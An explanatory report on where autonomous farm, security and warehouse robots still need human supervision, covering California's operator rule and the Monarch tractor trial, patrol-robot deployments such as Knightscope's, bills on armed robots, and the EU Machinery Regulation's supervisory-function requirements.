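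The seasonal pattern is the best clue that the pace of work contributes to injuries. During Prime Day, a building handles far more orders than in the week before, with much the same robots. But warehouses also hire temporary staff for busy periods, and these workers may get hurt more often because they are new. A better test would follow sites that introduced robots without raising quotas, and record whether each injury came from a collision, a fall or a repeated movement. If pace is the main cause, better sensors and closer supervision of the robots would prevent few of these injuries, and lower quotas would prevent more.

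## Where do farm robots still need people?

Driverless machines already spray orchards and treat vines on commercial farms, usually with someone nearby to start them, clear faults and keep other people away. In some places the law requires that person whether or not the machine needs one. California, the best-documented example, bars most driverless farm work around employees and has debated the ban since 2018.

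### The machines and their attendants

Six Thorvald robots from Saga Robotics work at night on 200 acres of organic vineyard near Hopland, in northern California. They shine ultraviolet light on the vines to suppress mildew, so the grower doesn't have to spray sulphur. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that nobody rides on the robots, which weigh about 900 pounds each, but a person in the field controls them. Castoro Cellars, further south, used the same model for three seasons and expanded to more than 600 acres in May 2026.

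Orchard sprayers from GUSS, a company in Fresno County, need somebody at the edge of the field. Chief operating officer Gary Thompson told Rice Farming that one person monitors up to eight machines from a laptop in a pickup. Orchard spraying suits driverless machines because other people have little reason to be in the orchard at the time, and the machine doesn't have to judge individual plants.

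Weeding requires judgement about which plants are weeds and which are crops. Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder uses a trained vision system to tell them apart and burns the weeds with lasers. It is normally attached behind an ordinary tractor, so a person does all the driving while the software chooses thousands of targets without anyone's approval. In 2025 the company introduced a kit that also drives the tractor, with staff in a remote control room who can step in.

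Farms often have stronger reasons to use autonomous tractors than replacing the driver. According to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, manufacturers expect much of the saving to come from more precise use of fuel and pesticides. Tim Bucher, who runs the farm-automation company Agtonomy, says farms using its technology in other states have not needed less human labour.

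### What makes fields difficult

Berg (2022) discusses a driverless tractor from the start-up Monarch Tractor in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, written for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. Berg notes that dust blocks cameras, humidity fogs their lenses, and extreme heat or cold affects sensors and computers. The tractor stops if conditions blind its sensors or if its satellite signal becomes too weak. Stopping is usually the safe response, but each stop may require someone to intervene, and one dust cloud or signal failure can stop several machines together. Agri-Pulse reports that labour representatives asked what happens if eight tractors stop at once, which is as many machines as the person in the GUSS pickup supervises.

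Stopping is less reliable on slopes, since a heavy machine can slide on wet ground with its brakes on. Monarch's tractor measures its tilt and shuts down before it tips far enough to roll over. Cal/OSHA still barred it from driving itself on the sloping parts of one vineyard where the company tested it.

Some farm jobs keep people close to the machines, which makes them harder to protect. Workers walk beside tractors and trailers to harvest lettuce and broccoli or lay irrigation lines, and tall crops can hide them. During Monarch's tests, Cal/OSHA required workers to wear high-visibility vests and forbade them to lie down or wear headphones in the field. Their safety therefore depended partly on following these rules, which a worker who fainted in the heat could not do.

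Even at low speed, the tractor has little time to stop. Cal/OSHA limited it to 5 kilometres an hour and required it to stop before anyone came within about 2 metres. If it first detects a worker 5 metres ahead who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, it has about 1.3 seconds to brake to a standstill. That is too little time for a remote operator to react reliably.

### How often field robots get stuck

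Few public figures show how often people have to intervene, and the best ones come from small research robots and are now dated. In 2021, researchers at the University of Illinois reported on CropFollow, a learned camera system that steers a robot between crop rows under the leaves. The robot averaged 485 metres per intervention, compared with 286 for a system based on laser scanning. With rows 75 centimetres apart, a hectare contains about 13.3 kilometres of row, so a person would have to intervene about 27 times per hectare with CropFollow.

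How much help a farm robot needs depends heavily on the season. A 2024 test compared CropFollow with its successor, CropFollow++, in late-season fields where leaves often blocked the camera. Over about 1.9 kilometres each, CropFollow had 33 collisions and CropFollow++ had 13. The newer system still collided once every 146 metres, or roughly 90 times per hectare. A grower who tries a robot in June may therefore badly underestimate how much help it will need in September.

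Vineyards are easier for robots because the rows are wider and stay in place for decades. The Thorvald operations suggest that robots can cover hundreds of acres of vineyard, but acreage alone doesn't show how often the attendant has to step in.

### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it moves under its own power. The state adopted the first version around 1960 and the present wording in 1977. The operator of a furrow-guided machine may instead walk alongside it, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of the route and anyone nearby, and the machine may not exceed 2 miles an hour.

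The rule requiring someone in the driver's seat was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors, according to Agri-Pulse. Rollovers are still the leading cause of fatal farm accidents. The rule therefore exposes drivers to rollovers, a risk they would not face with a driverless tractor, to protect people on the ground from a risk that nobody has measured well.

Manufacturers have tried twice to change the rule. Their trade association, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, petitioned in November 2018. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the rules that Cal/OSHA enforces, refused in May 2019 because there was so little safety research. Monarch petitioned in December 2021. *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) recommended setting up an advisory committee, partly because the code does not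 make clear whether someone supervising from a laptop counts as being at the controls. Cal/OSHA considered the wording clear and wanted to wait for the results of a trial Monarch had already begun. The board agreed with Cal/OSHA by four votes to three in June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

### The Monarch trial

In August 2021, after 19 months of negotiation, Cal/OSHA gave Monarch and two vineyards an exemption for up to five years. It covered three tractors and grape-growing work such as mowing and spraying. The trial had three stages:

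| Stage | Length | Where the operator is | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hours or one year, whichever is later | On the tractor | Stays aboard at all times |
| 2 | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | Elsewhere on the site | Answers alerts, checks the video at least twice an hour, and brakes remotely if the tractor fails to |
| 3 | No fixed length | Elsewhere on the site | Monitors the video |

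In Stage 2, if the tractor braked automatically for a person or a worker pressed an emergency stop, the remote operator still had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it again.

Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. An operator alerted to every detection would have received 69 alerts an hour, more than one a minute. Cal/OSHA rightly called the data too limited to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. With no injuries in 590 hours, the true injury rate could be as high as one every 200 hours, at 95% confidence. Completing the first two stages without an injury would only have improved that limit to about one every 330 hours.

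The detections count only the people whom the tractor noticed. Calculating a miss rate would have required an observer or a separate camera to record everyone who came near it. On a visit in February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff found that workers had been taken out of the fields where the tractors were being tested. As Berg wrote, this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid them. Dave Harrison, a member of the standards board, later said that the trial's data was also inaccurate.

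The design of the trial may have encouraged the vineyards to clear their fields of workers. Monarch could move to the next stage only if there had been no close calls, meaning nobody had to move quickly out of the tractor's way, and there could be none if no workers were present. It would have been better to allow a few close calls, investigate each one, and require a minimum number of encounters with people.

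Patrick O'Connor, a winemaker who tested a Monarch tractor for three years, called it dangerous in self-driving mode and said it hit the vines, Farm Equipment reports. Monarch laid off 97 workers on 19 November 2025 and later sold its assets to Caterpillar, according to Shipp's *Monarch Tractor's Rise and Reset*. The vineyards' five-year exemption outlasted the company's collapse but was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

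### The light-machine proposal

Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles in a memo dated 30 August 2024. The agency explained that a field without employees is not a workplace under its jurisdiction, so driverless machines may work there. For fields with people in them, it proposed starting with machines under 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and 2 miles an hour, fitted with independent contact bumpers.

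Eric Berg defended the idea at a meeting of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board that November. Light robots would produce a lot of data because they work close to people, and they are much less likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. The speed limit also addressed the worry that robots would force people to work faster, causing more heat illness and strain injuries.

The bumpers are a sensible requirement because they don't depend on a camera detecting a person, but they need to be deep. A robot moving at 2 miles an hour that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs about 25 centimetres to stop, and loose soil would probably increase that.

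The weight limit is harder to defend. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* points out that ordinary ride-on lawn mowers weigh 300 to 700 pounds and have 13 to 24 horsepower. A Thorvald weighs nearly twice the limit but about a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer. Board chair Joseph Alioto worried that the proposal would cover too few machines to produce useful data. Another member, Nola Kennedy, suggested limiting the kind of work instead, starting with jobs such as spraying that keep people out of the field anyway. Harrison preferred Cal/OSHA's narrower limits because he did not want to put employees at risk to collect data.

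The board set up an advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators, which met three times between March and August 2025. Board staff then presented four options:

- allow only light, slow machines around people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require state approval of every machine before it is used commercially
- make no new rule for now

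Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future* reports that staff recommended state approval for machines that work around people, but Alioto quickly dismissed the idea. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) reports that on 20 November 2025 the board declined to vote and told the committee to look for a faster solution. AEM had warned that a process modelled on the state's rules for self-driving cars could take nearly a decade.

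Little has happened in public since then. By the end of August 2026, the committee had not met for a year, the subject had not been on any board agenda that year, and there was no proposed rule for public comment. The Mendocino Voice said the board's 17 September meeting was the earliest at which anything could appear.

Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, considers the Hopland robots' night work consistent with the exception for empty fields, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this. An attendant who walks among the vines is presumably an employee in the work area, so the attendant's presence might make the operator rule apply. An attendant in a pickup outside the field avoids that problem but is further away when a robot gets stuck.

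### Is the deadlock real?

Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, describes an impasse in which unions want safety data from Californian farms but the law prevents farms from collecting it. He is partly right, because the rule bars the ordinary commercial work that would show how workers behave around an empty tractor and how quickly a remote operator responds.

But much of the missing evidence can be collected without running a tractor unmanned. A tractor can drive itself among workers with an operator aboard, as in stage 1 of the trial, while independent cameras record which workers it fails to detect. This appears to satisfy the operator rule. Farms can also test braking, boundaries and signal loss in empty fields, using dummies hidden among the vines. An exemption like Monarch's can allow driverless work around people. The law made the data slow and expensive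 to collect, but the people who ran the trial also missed their chance to collect it.

Exemptions are difficult for small companies to pursue. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, told the board that start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and can't wait a year or more for permits. Monarch's negotiations alone took 19 months. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls the ban absurd because similar machines already operate without a rider in parks and on roadsides. Bucher would go further and count the software as the operator, which would satisfy the rule's wording but provide no evidence about safety.

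Union representatives have reason to distrust the evidence so far. Board members affiliated with unions objected in 2022 that Monarch had not involved unions in its trial. Rob Carrion, who represented the Operating Engineers union on the committee, wants more information on incidents and near misses. This is reasonable because near misses are far more common than injuries and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. John Shutske, a safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has proposed recorders that would log near misses automatically.

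Light robots could supply some of this evidence quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. At Monarch's rate of 69 detections an hour, that would take about 435 hours, but many detections would be of the same worker seen again. If only one in ten counts as a separate encounter, six robots would need about 725 hours each, which they could complete in one long season.

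However, a miss rate of one in 10,000 would still mean one miss every 145 hours at 69 encounters an hour. That rate might be acceptable for a slow robot with a good bumper, but far too high for a tractor that can crush someone. The light-machine route could therefore settle the question for light machines and improve the detectors that tractors use, but tractors would still need separate proof of their braking and of much lower miss rates. The route would work better with compulsory reporting of near misses and a weight limit high enough to include robots that farms already use, perhaps 1,000 pounds.

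### Places that allow driverless machines

Federal law has no equivalent of California's operator rule, and the law firm Haynes Boone found no similar restriction in any other state's safety programme. In Britain and Australia, general safety law makes employers responsible for the risks of their machinery, and voluntary codes explain how to manage those risks. Britain's code, BS 8646, dates from 2023, and Australian grain growers, machinery dealers and precision-farming specialists published theirs in 2021. Farms there have to assess their own sites, train their staff and plan for emergencies, but they don't need permission for each machine.

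This lets a grower match supervision to the field. A robot in a fenced paddock may need only somebody on call, while the same robot beside a public footpath may need someone watching it. The weakness is that the grower who benefits from less supervision also judges whether it is safe.

Driverless tractors have been used more freely outside California for years, but that use has not produced the safety evidence California lacks. The committee found that injury figures for these machines barely exist anywhere. Agri-Pulse attributes this mainly to accident records, which don't separate them from ordinary tractors. The absence of reported injuries elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of safety. Adding a box to accident forms to mark whether the machine was driving itself would be a cheap improvement.

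### ISO 18497

Codes and regulations can both draw on ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machines. The 2018 edition required a machine to detect people and obstacles, stay within its working area, and check that the danger zone was clear before each movement. If something entered that zone, the machine had to sound or show an alarm and go into a safe state. A local or remote operator also had to be able to start, stop and adequately supervise the machine, a requirement similar to the European Union's supervisory function. But Kernazitskas noted that the standard set no specific benchmarks, so there was no required detection rate for manufacturers to cite or regulators to enforce.

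The 2024 edition covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. Part 1 sets out design principles and vocabulary. Part 2 covers systems that protect people and objects in the machine's path. Part 3 covers the zones in which a machine may operate autonomously, which matter because a vineyard's boundary may run along a road or a school. Part 4 covers verification and validation, which check that the machine meets its design requirements and that those requirements are adequate for its intended use. Part 4 is the most relevant to California's dispute, because a shared test would let the board compare machines before they have a track record around workers.

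The choice of test is critical when the detector is a trained network. In 2016, Kim Steen, Peter Christiansen and colleagues at Aarhus University trained a network to find the barrel-shaped test obstacle specified in a draft of the earlier standard. In row crops, 99.9% of the objects it flagged were the obstacle, but it did not detect people in the same pictures. Today's detectors are much better at recognizing people, but a network can still learn to pass a test without learning what the test represents. A useful field test would put realistic dummies, some crouching or lying down, in the crop where the machine will work, and repeat the test in dust, in low sun and when the leaves are thickest.

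## Where do security robots still need people?

Patrol robots can often move safely around people on flat, familiar ground without human help, but people still make most of the important judgements about whether something a robot detects is a problem. Knightscope, which has more known patrol-robot contracts in the United States than any other company, recently bought a firm of human guards.

### Moving safely and judging what it sees

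Knightscope's K5 is an egg-shaped robot that weighs roughly 400 pounds, travels at up to 3 miles an hour and can't use stairs, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. If so, the robot detected the boy but still hit him. Stopping would have been easier for people nearby to predict than swerving, although the boy could still have run into a stationary robot.

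People disagree more about what counts as suspicious than about basic safety rules, such as not running over a child. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians* describes a camera system that flags someone at 3:42 a.m. for repeatedly approaching a side entrance in the rain and retreating. An analyst watches the video, checks the door records and decides that the person may just want shelter. The system correctly flagged the behaviour as unusual, but the video alone couldn't show what the person intended. The example is convincing, even though one of the article's two authors is an executive at Allied Universal, a guard company with an interest in keeping people in the job.

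Real threats are also rare, so most alarms are false even with a good detector, and developers have few recordings of break-ins for training. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor whose work on drone operators helped define fan-out, told 404 Media for *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that AI can perform "miserably" outside its training data. A false alarm can also do harm after the robot has stopped, because the guard or police officer who responds arrives expecting a criminal.

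Judging whether something is an incident is easier at a site that is closed to everyone, such as a locked yard at night, than in a public car park, where people are expected. Finding anyone in the yard is almost enough to call it an incident, though the person may be an employee who came back for a phone.

### How many programmes have ended?

Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, found at least 21 security-robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Its reporters searched news articles and contacted the contract holders, and it published the findings with 404 Media in August 2026.

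That is 62% of the programmes they found, but it isn't the industry's failure rate. Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in mid-2020, according to company disclosures quoted by IPVM, so the count must have missed many deployments. Reporters are more likely to hear about a robot that a mayor unveils than one behind a hospital, and more likely to cover a cancellation than a renewal. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint* summarises a company announcement of 21 robot renewals, including a health system in its ninth year and an entertainment company in its eighth. The count also combines pilots that ended as planned with contracts that unhappy customers cut short. It does show that customers often stop using the robots, at least in the programmes that became public.

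Dublin, Ohio, put a K5 security robot called DubBot in a parking garage on 25 July 2025 and ended the programme on 12 May 2026. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. A second robot, meant for a park, never went into service. After an expected refund, the city will have paid $67,548, or about $230 for each day DubBot was on duty. A round-the-clock guard at $25 an hour would cost $600 a day, so the robot was cheaper if it did a guard's work, but the city can't tell whether it did. Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, reports that Dublin collected no other performance measures. The city also fitted gate arms and mirrors at the garage, which would have made it hard to isolate the robot's effect.

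The same city has had much more success with robots that don't have to judge people. The City of Dublin's *Dublin Introduces Two New Autonomous Mowers* calls the mowing pilot a success and announces an expansion to larger parks.

San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and decided against a one-year, $21,000 lease. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and responded inefficiently to a door alarm. Knutsson adds that its camera focus, live video and live audio were also faulty. The robot was therefore not much use even as a camera for a remote guard, regardless of how well it could recognise a threat.

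New York's police rented a Knightscope K5 robot to patrol the Times Square subway station between midnight and 6 a.m., and ended the pilot in 2024 after nearly six months. Popular Science reports that an officer often accompanied the robot, partly to protect it from vandals, and that a security officer rarely saw it away from its charger. The robot reportedly cost $9 an hour. *System Summary*, from a Carnegie Mellon University student project on Knightscope's robots, puts a police officer's cost at $50 to $150 an hour, so an escorted hour would have cost at least $59, most of it for the officer the robot was supposed to relieve.

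Daxbot, an Oregon company, has lost customers too. Salem, Oregon, used three of the company's robots to deter trespassing in a parking garage, then ended the pilot in April 2026 for lack of further funding. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot that ordered an onlooker to leave was mocked in a viral video, and the robots have since disappeared from the city. The company now surveys pavements to check whether they meet disability-access rules, and at least nine cities have hired it. Like the mowers, a survey robot has to move safely among people but doesn't have to judge their intentions.

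Newer security robots still need people. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (September 2026) reported on an Argentine police centre testing two Chinese robots. Their patrol functions weren't ready for public streets because the machines still relied on basic routines and movements programmed at the factory.

### Do patrol robots deter crime?

The absence of arrests in DubBot's record doesn't show whether the robot was useful. It may have deterred thieves, it may have missed them, or none may have been coming anyway. Even a complete absence of crime would have been weak evidence that the robot worked, because a garage that averages two thefts a year has about a one-in-five chance of going ten months without any.

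Knightscope's website has described its technology as "known to be effective at reducing crime", according to Popular Science. In *Meet the Autonomous Security Force*, Li (2026), the company's chief executive, asserts that visible patrols change behaviour but gives no crime figures. Knightscope also advertises that its machines have run autonomously for more than 4.4 million hours, but that figure doesn't measure what they prevented.

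Other companies rely on testimony. In Atlanta, the security firm Undaunted patrols apartment complexes with four-legged robots. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* quotes a property manager who used to see drug dealing and car break-ins, and a tenant who no longer hears gunshots. The robots may not have caused these changes, even if the changes are real, because complexes tend to hire security when crime is unusually bad, and bad spells often end on their own.

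Such a comparison can easily mislead. In Salem, complaints about the garage fell drastically *after* the robots left, and a police sergeant couldn't say whether traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols was responsible. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that visible cameras can sometimes deter crime without the expense of a guard's salary, but says it isn't clear that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people. He calls them "security theater". That slightly overstates the evidence, which is too poor to show that the robots don't work.

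A security robot company with many customers could test whether its robots reduce crime by rotating them among a few dozen similar car parks in random order and comparing reported crimes in the months with and without a robot. The comparison would include crimes in the surrounding streets, in case thieves moved there.

### Knightscope's seven levels

In June 2026 Li set out a chain of seven levels through which every event at a customer's site is supposed to pass:

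| Level | Who handles the event | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots and sensors | Patrol, detect and classify activity |
| 2 | AI agents | Sort events and close the routine ones |
| 3 | Robots and software together | Move robots and cameras towards the event, issue automated warnings |
| 4 | Remote analyst | Verify the event, speak to people at the site, coordinate a response |
| 5 | Remote lead | Assess the risk and decide whether to escalate |
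| 6 | Licensed guard, armed or unarmed | Respond in person |
| 7 | Police | Take over once the event meets the legal threshold |

These levels rank who handles an event, not how autonomous the robot is. The human role grows as the number rises, whereas on SAE's driving scale it shrinks. On the same night, one robot could record a stray cat that gets no further than Level 2 and a break-in that reaches Level 7, without driving any differently. A teleoperated robot could send events through the same chain. A buyer can't infer from "Level 7" that a robot is advanced, because it means only that the police came.

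Level 2 deserves the most scrutiny because its software can close an event before anyone sees it. Li says roughly nine in ten conventional alarms are false, so some filtering is necessary. But if 100 of 1,000 alarms are real and the software wrongly closes 5% of those, five real incidents will be mixed in with about 900 correctly closed alarms. An analyst who checked 100 of the closed alarms at random would more likely than not miss all five, so a site needs to check regularly and compare the closed alarms with thefts or damage discovered later.

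Events that get through go to an analyst, whom a Knightscope job advert calls a "human-in-the-loop". The advertised shifts include weekend nights, when the analyst's attention may fade during long quiet periods.

The guards at Level 6 come from Event Risk, which Knightscope bought in February 2026. The purchase added 400 security staff, according to BriefGlance's *Knightscope Posts Modest Revenue Growth, Bets on Event Risk Acquisition*, and Rocking Robots' *Knightscope is building an army part robots part humans* reports that Event Risk will become Knightscope Security Force. Knightscope says that "robots shouldn't work alone", and in its new model people verify events, handle ambiguity and respond.

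That is a surprising position for a company that used to offer robots as a cheaper alternative to guards, but it may have made the purchase for financial reasons rather than because the robots fell short. Knightscope lost $33.8 million in 2025 on revenue of $11.3 million, and guarding brings in money quickly. It made $6 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and the guards presumably account for much of the increase.

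### Which decisions stay with people?

**Identifying a suspect** still requires human judgment. ČT24's *V Dubaji policistům pomáhá hlídkový robot s AI* describes a fully automated patrol robot that Dubai's police presented at a tourist attraction. The robot can recognise faces and follow a suspect, but a match only indicates that two faces look alike. Popular Science noted in 2024 that face recognition had contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States, nearly all of Black people. Human officers made those arrests, so human approval alone isn't enough. The person reviewing a match needs other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, and the authority to reject the match.

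**Confronting someone** requires listening as well as speaking. Undaunted's founder says that a person speaks through all its robots. This lets a tenant explain that the car is his, and it keeps the operator out of danger. Knightscope allows automated warnings at Level 3, which is reasonable in a locked yard, where a mistake would only annoy an employee working late. In a public place, the robot may order someone to leave who has a right to stay. A robot also can't make anyone obey, as the onlooker in Tempe discovered.

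**Calling the police** brings armed officers who initially know only what is in the message. In Knightscope's process, two remote employees can examine an event before the police are called. A thief may escape while they check, but for a theft that delay seems acceptable. An emergency button is different because the person who presses it has already judged that help is needed, and the K5's button connects directly to a human.

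**Using force** is the decision with the strongest case for human control, because nobody can undo a serious injury. In 2016, police in Dallas chose to detonate an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot, killing an armed suspect. The usual justification for an officer shooting a gunman is self-defence, which doesn't apply to a robot because it has no life to defend. A robot making the decision would still have to judge whether somebody else was in immediate danger and whether milder action would work, and both are difficult to judge.

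### Rules on armed robots

Massachusetts has the most advanced bill on the subject, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). H.5444 would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, and the use of any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain a person. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports mandatory prison sentences of 18 months to five years. The military and some defence contractors would be exempt. Police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats, but they would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter.

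The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* lists it as pending in a Senate committee since 21 May. The formal session was due to end on 31 July. If the bill became law, a private patrol robot could not pin a trespasser against a wall. Courts might also have to decide when a shouted order to get back becomes a threat.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in September 2024, although both chambers had approved it unanimously. He argued that it would prevent police from using robots in potentially beneficial ways, including some uses of force. The Massachusetts exceptions for bomb disposal and imminent threats cover the most persuasive examples of robots keeping officers out of danger.

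California's AB 481 lets police use remotely piloted ground vehicles only with their local governing body's approval, as Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481* explains. Their duties then include an annual report and a public meeting, according to City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*. Public pressure can change local decisions, as it did when San Francisco approved a policy that let police kill suspects with remote-controlled robots, then reversed it after protests. But Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, checked the websites of all 58 sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments and found that many lacked the required policies or reports. The term "remotely piloted" also fits a bomb-disposal robot better than a K5, which drives itself, and the law doesn't cover a shopping centre's private robot.

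In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and other manufacturers pledged not to weaponise their robots. The pledge doesn't bind other companies, and Mintz notes that some sellers already offer robots with flamethrowers.

Police mostly want robots for scouting. New York ended its lease on a Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, then brought the model back two years later for places too dangerous for officers. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* reports that the US immigration agency ICE plans to spend up to $2 million on the same model, to be operated remotely to inspect buildings before officers go in. A person controls these robots throughout, which avoids the problem of unsupervised judgement but not the objection to how the agency uses the information they collect.

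### Objections to constant recording

A patrol robot records everyone it passes, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. *What the Watchbot Sees* reports that Knightscope's robots can collect faces, licence plates and signals from wireless devices. Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice calls this a mass surveillance system that nobody can hide from. New York's K5 recorded no sound, but critics feared that police would use face recognition on its pictures.

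The robots may save businesses and cities a lot of money, but that doesn't address the objection. A better reply is that many of these places already have fixed cameras, and a large, slow robot is at least easy to notice. But a robot can also approach people and collect their number plates or device signals wherever they are, which a camera above a door can't do. Some residents welcome the trade-off. The Atlanta tenant said he felt safer, though the neighbours who share his car park may not agree.

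Li points to accountability, since Knightscope's system logs every patrol and action. Experience with fixed licence-plate cameras suggests that logs help, but often only after misuse has occurred. Angell (2026), in *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, reports that officers in Georgia and other states have lost their jobs, and in some cases faced arrest, for misusing one company's cameras. At the University of Georgia's police department, investigators used records to trace 85 unauthorised searches to one IT employee, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. Deleting footage within days, unless someone has flagged an incident, would limit the damage in advance by leaving fewer recordings to misuse.

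## What do laws and safety standards require?

Machine-safety laws mostly set goals, such as preventing moving machines from injuring people nearby. Standards describe accepted ways to reach those goals. Committees of manufacturers, engineers and other interested parties write the standards, most of which are voluntary. The European Union has detailed rules for autonomous machines and puts most of the burden on the maker, while the United States relies mainly on the employer.

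### How European law and standards fit together

The main European law is the Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). On 20 January 2027 it replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. Robots placed on the market under the directive before then don't have to meet the new rules.

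The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) sets essential health and safety requirements. The technical details come mainly from harmonised standards, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. If a maker follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers. The maker may choose another design but must then show in its technical file that the design meets the requirements, according to the Regulation's recitals (the reasons given at the start of a law).

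For some safety equipment, following a standard is only partly voluntary, because a maker that departs from it has to pay for an assessment by a notified body, an outside testing organisation with official approval.

| What the maker sells | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most robots | The maker |
| A separate device that detects people, or a separate safety controller | The maker if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
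| A safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

The last row covers only safety functions. Even if a learned policy chooses every movement of an arm, the maker can assess the whole arm itself as long as an ordinary scanner and brake protect people. If the arm has a self-evolving safety function, the notified body examines only that function.

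A company that builds robots for its own warehouses, as Amazon does, also counts as a manufacturer. The Regulation doesn't apply to tractors under the EU's separate tractor law, but does apply to machinery mounted on them. It probably covers a small robot that treats vines, but may not cover a driverless tractor. It also excludes machines specially designed for police or military use, though not a patrol robot made for business parks.

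### What the supervisor must be able to see and do

The Regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that move around and can perform their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. These rules cover a self-driving warehouse cart but not a picking arm bolted to the floor.

"Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a supervisor check on it remotely without watching all the time. The European Union requires this function to give the supervisor:

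- a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning
- an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation has arisen or is about to, and the supervisor needs to intervene

The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

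The last rule effectively requires someone to be on call. A patrol robot that works for three days without help needs an active supervisory function for all 72 hours. The rule could also interrupt work in a vineyard with poor reception, since a robot that loses its connection would presumably have to stop even if nothing else was wrong.

The Regulation doesn't set a maximum response time or limit how many robots one person may supervise, so a supervisor could take two hours to answer an alert without breaking any numerical limit. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the Regulation specifies neither when human supervision is required nor how to staff it. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from Europe's farm-machinery industry, describes having a supervisor as a "possibility". That seems too relaxed for machines the rule covers,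 because they can't operate with the supervisory function switched off. But the words "where relevant" make it debatable which machines the rule covers.

The list of permitted orders also excludes most remote assistance. A supervisor may move a stuck cart to a safe place, but the list does not include choosing another aisle so the cart can finish its delivery. A maker could presumably offer this as a separate control. Teleoperation has its own rules, which require the machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time.

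Alerting the supervisor to unforeseen situations may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a robot can make a mistake without detecting anything wrong. Under the Regulation, if current technology cannot meet an objective, the maker must come as close as possible. Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This rule fits the evidence that attention fades over long, quiet shifts, and it favours good alerts over constant screen-watching.

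The robot also must not depend on its supervisor for protection. Its control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's orders, so a remote restart must not override person detection. The robot must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Few growers will enclose a whole vineyard, so most field robots will have to detect people among the leaves.

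### Behaviour that develops after sale

Before selling a robot that will keep learning, the maker must assess the foreseeable hazards of the intended changes in its behaviour. For example, if a cart learns faster routes, the maker must consider whether it might learn to take blind corners at speed. The recitals extend this duty to software updates the maker already plans at the time of sale.

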